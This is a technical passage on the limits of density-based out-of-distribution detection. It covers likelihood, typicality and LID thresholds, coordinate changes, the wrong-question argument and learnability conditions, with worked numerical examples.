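No likelihood test can distinguish either distribution from the Gaussian, but other tests can. Rejecting points on the diagonal catches every diagonal outlier and causes no false alarms, because a Gaussian sample lands on that line with probability zero. The folded outliers are much harder to detect because half of all Gaussian samples also have coordinates with matching signs. Even the best test has an AUROC of 0.75 and catches only 10 percent of these outliers at a false alarm rate of 5 percent.

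Adding an LID threshold would not catch the diagonal outliers, even though they lie on a line. LID describes the model's density around an input, not the set the outliers come from. This Gaussian is equally wide in both directions, so the LID is 2 everywhere.

The proof also extends to several statistics if $\phi$ is the vector of all of them. Two smooth statistics of a CIFAR-10-sized image generally leave 3,070 directions in which the image can change without affecting either. Even the 1,353 layer-wise gradients that Dauncey and colleagues compute would leave 1,719 such directions.

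In the 3,072-dimensional Gaussian, a point with one coordinate of $\sqrt{3{,}072} \approx 55.4$ and zeros elsewhere has exactly the average log-likelihood, so it gets the best possible typicality score. Its LID is 3,072, the same as every other point's. Yet the chance that a sample has any coordinate beyond ±10 is less than $10^{-19}$. A test of the largest coordinate, or of whether the coordinates look Gaussian, would reject this point.

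Typicality can do better or worse than chance when the likelihood's AUROC is 0.5, although Zhang and colleagues remark that it does no better than chance whenever the likelihood does no better. Their remark is true if the log-likelihoods of outliers and in-distribution inputs have identical distributions, because the typicality score depends only on the log-likelihood, but an AUROC of 0.5 does not imply identical distributions. Suppose both sets of log-likelihoods are normal with the same mean, but the outliers' standard deviation is three times as large. The single-threshold test then has an AUROC of 0.5 and the typicality test 0.80. If the outliers' standard deviation is a third as large instead, the typicality test's AUROC falls to 0.20. A narrower spread of outlier log-likelihoods is why typicality did worse than chance on CelebA faces with Bomatter and colleagues' CIFAR-10 flow.

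### Overlapping distributions

The support of a distribution is roughly the set of inputs it can produce. Zhang and colleagues argue that every test must make some errors if the supports of the outliers and the in-distribution overlap. Their own diagonal outliers are a counterexample, because they lie entirely within the Gaussian's support, yet a test that rejects the diagonal makes no errors. Errors are unavoidable only when the two distributions share probability, as the Gaussian and the folded outliers do.

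The distinction matters for images, which may lie on manifolds of different dimensions. Kamkari and colleagues assume that the manifolds of the outliers and the in-distribution data do not overlap, because OOD detection would otherwise be ill-posed. But if the training data have a density on a surface, a curve of outliers within that surface has zero probability under the in-distribution. A perfect test could therefore exist even though the manifolds overlap, but finding it would require knowing the curve.

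Overlap also allows a wrong model to detect outliers better than the true one. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best test for outliers with density $q$ is a threshold on $p(x)/q(x)$. If that ratio can be scaled to integrate to one, a model with density

$$p_\theta(x) = \frac{1}{C}\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

turns the ordinary likelihood threshold into the best possible test. The true density $p$ can match it only if it ranks inputs in the same order.

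In a practical example, Zhang and colleagues found that a worse-fitting copy of a Glow flow detected CelebA faces better than the original. They deliberately made the copy smaller and stopped its training early. It gave both sets of images lower likelihoods than the original did, but the likelihoods of the faces fell more. The experiment used one pair of models and one set of outliers, so it shows only that this can happen. It could not happen if the supports were disjoint, because the true density would then separate the two sets perfectly.

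### The choice of coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh propose that, with unlimited data and a perfect model, a detector should treat an input the same way however someone encodes it, provided the encoding loses no information. Density thresholds fail this requirement. For one-dimensional data, replacing each value with its cumulative probability gives a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. For data with more dimensions, the same method works one coordinate at a time, using

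$$z_i = F(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}),$$

where $F$ is the cumulative distribution of $x_i$ given the earlier coordinates. The result is uniform on a cube, so the density is 1 and the log-density 0 at every point. A likelihood threshold cannot rank the inputs. The entropy is also 0, so every input is perfectly typical.

Le Lan and Dinh can also produce almost any ranking they like. Let $s$ be any continuous positive function that stays above some positive minimum. Replacing only the last coordinate with

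$$z_D = \int_0^{x_D} \frac{p(x_1,\dots,x_{D-1},t)}{s(x_1,\dots,x_{D-1},t)}\,dt$$

changes the density of each input $x$ to $s(x)$. They even show how to swap the densities of two chosen points while leaving the distribution as a whole unchanged. The method makes the data uniform, rotates a small region until the points trade places, and then reverses the first step. Knowing that a flow maps its data to a standard Gaussian therefore doesn't settle which inputs should count as outliers.

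The tests can also fail on ordinary colour values, as another example from Le Lan and Dinh shows. Nearly all pixels are close to black, about one in a thousand is white, and one in ten thousand is a particular dark grey. The near-black pixels are a thousand times as common as the white ones but occupy a thousand times the volume, so the two groups have the same density. (Le Lan and Dinh print the share of white pixels as $1001^{-3}$, but the equal densities they report require 1/1001.) Both the likelihood and typicality tests reject only the dark grey, while a person looking at the picture would pick out the white pixels.

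Zhang and colleagues reply that a change of coordinates multiplies the density by a finite factor, so a density of zero stays zero. Outliers outside the support can therefore never rank above in-distribution inputs. Le Lan and Dinh counter that adding even slight Gaussian noise to the images would make the density positive everywhere.

For a perfect model, that noise would hardly matter. Suppose it has a standard deviation of 0.01, with pixel values from 0 to 1, and an image of a house number lies at a distance of 5 from the nearest possible CIFAR-10 photograph. The image's log-density would be more than 100,000 nats below the photographs' average. The switch of colour coordinates that Dauncey and colleagues studied had far too small an effect to close that gap.

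Trained models have no such margin. Under Nalisnick and colleagues' Glow model, the same switch can have a larger effect than the average likelihood gap between house numbers and CIFAR-10 photographs, so it could change many individual rankings. The reply based on supports therefore holds for a perfect likelihood but not for the likelihoods that detectors use.

A smooth, invertible map preserves LID, since it turns a curve into another curve and a surface into another surface, but it can still change a flow's estimate of LID. That estimate depends on which singular values exceed the cutoff, and those values depend on the coordinates. In the earlier example of the sheet and the thread, multiplying the coordinate in which only the sheet is wide by 1,000 gives the thread a second wide direction, so with a cutoff of 0.01 both have an estimated LID of 2. FLIPD has a similar weakness because it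 adds equal noise along every coordinate, and rescaling a coordinate changes what counts as equal.

The argument about supports does not justify using LID either, because LID helps only when the model has mistakenly placed density around the outlier, which puts the outlier inside the model's support.

Likelihood ratios stay the same under a change of coordinates, because the change multiplies both densities by the same factor. Le Lan and Dinh consider them more promising for this reason. But the choice of coordinates can still affect the ratio if the method of building the reference depends on it. Dauncey and colleagues point out that Ren and colleagues' background model replaces pixel values uniformly at random, and what counts as uniform depends on how the image encodes colour.

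### The wrong-question argument

A density model estimates how probable an input is under the training distribution, whereas a detector needs the probability that the input came from somewhere else. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that confusing the two is a basic flaw in likelihood-based detection. If a share $\pi$ of inputs are outliers with density $q$, Bayes' rule gives

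$$\frac{P(\text{OOD}\mid x)}{P(\text{in-distribution}\mid x)} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\cdot\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}.$$

The model supplies only $p(x)$, so improving it need not improve detection.

In their simplest example, the in-distribution is a Gaussian with mean 0, the outliers have mean 2, and both have standard deviation 1. The model is a Gaussian with the same standard deviation and an adjustable mean $\mu$. The correct model, with $\mu = 0$, has an AUROC of 0.855. Moving $\mu$ away from the outliers makes the model worse but raises the AUROC, which approaches 0.921 as $\mu$ goes to minus infinity. Nearly all of this increase occurs by $\mu = -2$.

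The improvement depends on knowing which side the outliers are on. If they had mean −2 instead, the correct model would still score 0.855, but the model with $\mu = -2$ would score 0.145. A user who doesn't know where the outliers are has good reason to prefer the correct model.

Li and colleagues find a similar conflict in the features of an image classifier trained on ImageNet. They fit one Gaussian to each class, with a shared covariance matrix, and then gradually replace that matrix with the identity matrix. As they do, the fit to in-distribution images steadily worsens, while detection of ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs from other classes, steadily improves. The identity matrix gives all feature directions equal weight, which suits these outliers but may not suit others. In a related experiment with a different classifier, choosing the 32 directions that best revealed ImageNet-OOD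 worsened detection of textures and iNaturalist photographs.

Their experiment with pixels gives a less consistent result. They trained RealNVP flows of different sizes on CelebA and used CIFAR-10 as the outliers. The flows with the worst likelihoods detected outliers poorly. AUROC rose at first as the likelihoods improved, but eventually fell as they kept improving. A better model can still improve detection with a second statistic even when it worsens detection with the likelihood, as happened when Bomatter and Gouk enlarged their training set of brain recordings.

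Li and colleagues also tested a diffusion transformer, a large image generator trained on ImageNet. Its training loss detected textures very poorly and iNaturalist images reasonably well. The model could often reconstruct noisy textures accurately without having trained on them. The study included only one such model, so this result concerns how diffusion models generalise, not whether better density models are worse at detection.

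The training distribution can also contain distinctions that the user doesn't care about. Li and colleagues imagine a dataset with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If half the images show dogs, half show cats, and every breed within a species is equally common, each dog breed has a probability of 0.0005 and each cat breed 0.05. A perfect model of breeds would assign every dog a probability 100 times lower than every cat, although neither is an outlier. A model of species would assign dogs and cats the same probability, but someone first has to decide that species is the right level of detail.

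They make the same objection to typicality. In a high-dimensional Gaussian, the length of a sample and the average of its coordinates are both nearly constant, and the data don't determine which to test. The centre has a highly unusual length but a perfectly normal average. They add that points at the typical distance from the centre have unusual averages, which is true of the vector of 3,072 ones but not of most such points. The point with one coordinate of 55.4 and the rest zero passes both tests, since its average is only one standard deviation from zero.

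The missing quantity is indeed $q(x)$, but it cannot be estimated from in-distribution data. Training on known outliers helps only if future ones resemble them. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards, porcupines and a third class for outliers, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of the third. It recognised bottles and cans as outliers but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. Using a second threshold also requires an assumption about $q$, that some outliers score too high or are simpler than the training data.

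### Inputs chosen to pass both tests

Someone who knows the detector can search for unwanted inputs that satisfy both thresholds. Kim and Yoon's noise experiment suggests that this may be easy for house numbers under a CIFAR-10 flow. A little noise pushes their likelihoods from too high to too low, so somewhat less noise should give many of them a typical likelihood. The same noise might also raise their LID estimates above the threshold, since these estimates tend to rise with the amount of detail in an image.

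Researchers have studied deliberate attacks on density models, including in a 2020 paper by Pope, Balaji and Feizi on the adversarial robustness of flows, which Choi, Yoon and colleagues cite. But Nalisnick and colleagues tested typicality on existing datasets, and Kamkari and colleagues tested the dual-threshold rule on existing datasets and generated images. Neither set of results shows how often the detector would catch an input designed to pass it.

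Choi, Yoon and colleagues' brightness experiment shows why average performance can mislead. Across nine brightness levels, the likelihood ratio with a randomly perturbed reference had an average AUROC of 0.430 but failed almost completely on the darkest faces, while ROSE's AUROC was at least 0.774 at every level. The experiment was not an attack, but someone trying to evade a detector would choose the brightness at which it performs worst.

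Le Lan and Dinh warn that bad actors could use their change of coordinates to manipulate a detector without altering the model. Doing so would require control over how the system encodes its inputs, which someone who can only submit images would not normally have.

### Assumptions that would restore a guarantee

When the outlier distribution is unknown, any guarantee requires restrictions on where outliers can lie. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) prove several impossibility results, some of which hold even when the inlier and outlier distributions do not overlap, and conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere. For fully connected networks and non-overlapping distributions, they show OOD detection is learnable only if the set of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are $256^{3072}$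 possible 32 × 32 colour images, so a guarantee that depends on having enough training examples may have no practical value.

In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) ask when a detector trained only on in-distribution data can bring its error below any chosen level. They distinguish cases where one sample size works for every permitted distribution from cases where the required size depends on the distribution.

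| Assumption | Can a detector reach any error level? | Does one sample size work for all distributions? |
|---|---|---|
| The supports do not overlap | No | No |
| A known minimum distance separates the supports | Yes | Yes, if the in-distribution's diameter has a known limit |
| No overlap, and one of the two densities is smooth to a known degree | Yes | Yes, under the same condition |
| No overlap, and the in-distribution's support is convex | Not in two or more dimensions | No |
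| No overlap, and the in-distribution has a convex support and a density | Yes | No |

Disjoint supports are not enough because outliers could lie arbitrarily close to the training data, and no finite sample reveals how close. If the minimum distance $\tau$ between the supports is known, a detector can accept every input within $\tau$ of a training example and reject the rest. This nearest-neighbour rule needs no density model and never accepts an outlier, and its false alarm rate falls towards zero as the training set grows.

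The smoothness condition, called Hölder continuity, limits how quickly a density can change:

$$|p(x) - p(y)| \le C\,\lVert x-y\rVert^{a}.$$

If the in-distribution density at a training example is $h$, the density is positive everywhere within a distance of $(h/C)^{1/a}$ from that example, so no outlier can lie closer than that. With $h = 2$, $C = 10$ and $a = 1$, the distance is 0.2.

If the support is convex, meaning that it contains the line segment between any two of its points, the detector can accept everything inside the convex hull of the training examples, the smallest convex region that contains them. This can fail if the in-distribution has no density. For example, if most of the probability lies on the edge of a disc, new points on the edge will keep falling outside the hull. Convexity is also implausible for images, since the pixel average of two photographs is a double exposure.

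None of these results guarantees that thresholds on likelihood and LID will work together. That would require every outlier to have either a low likelihood or a low LID under the trained model, and a gap between the true distributions does not ensure this. The minimum distance $\tau$ also depends on the coordinates, because distances between pixel values differ from distances between a classifier's features. The user cannot estimate $\tau$ from in-distribution examples and has to rely on knowledge of what might go wrong.
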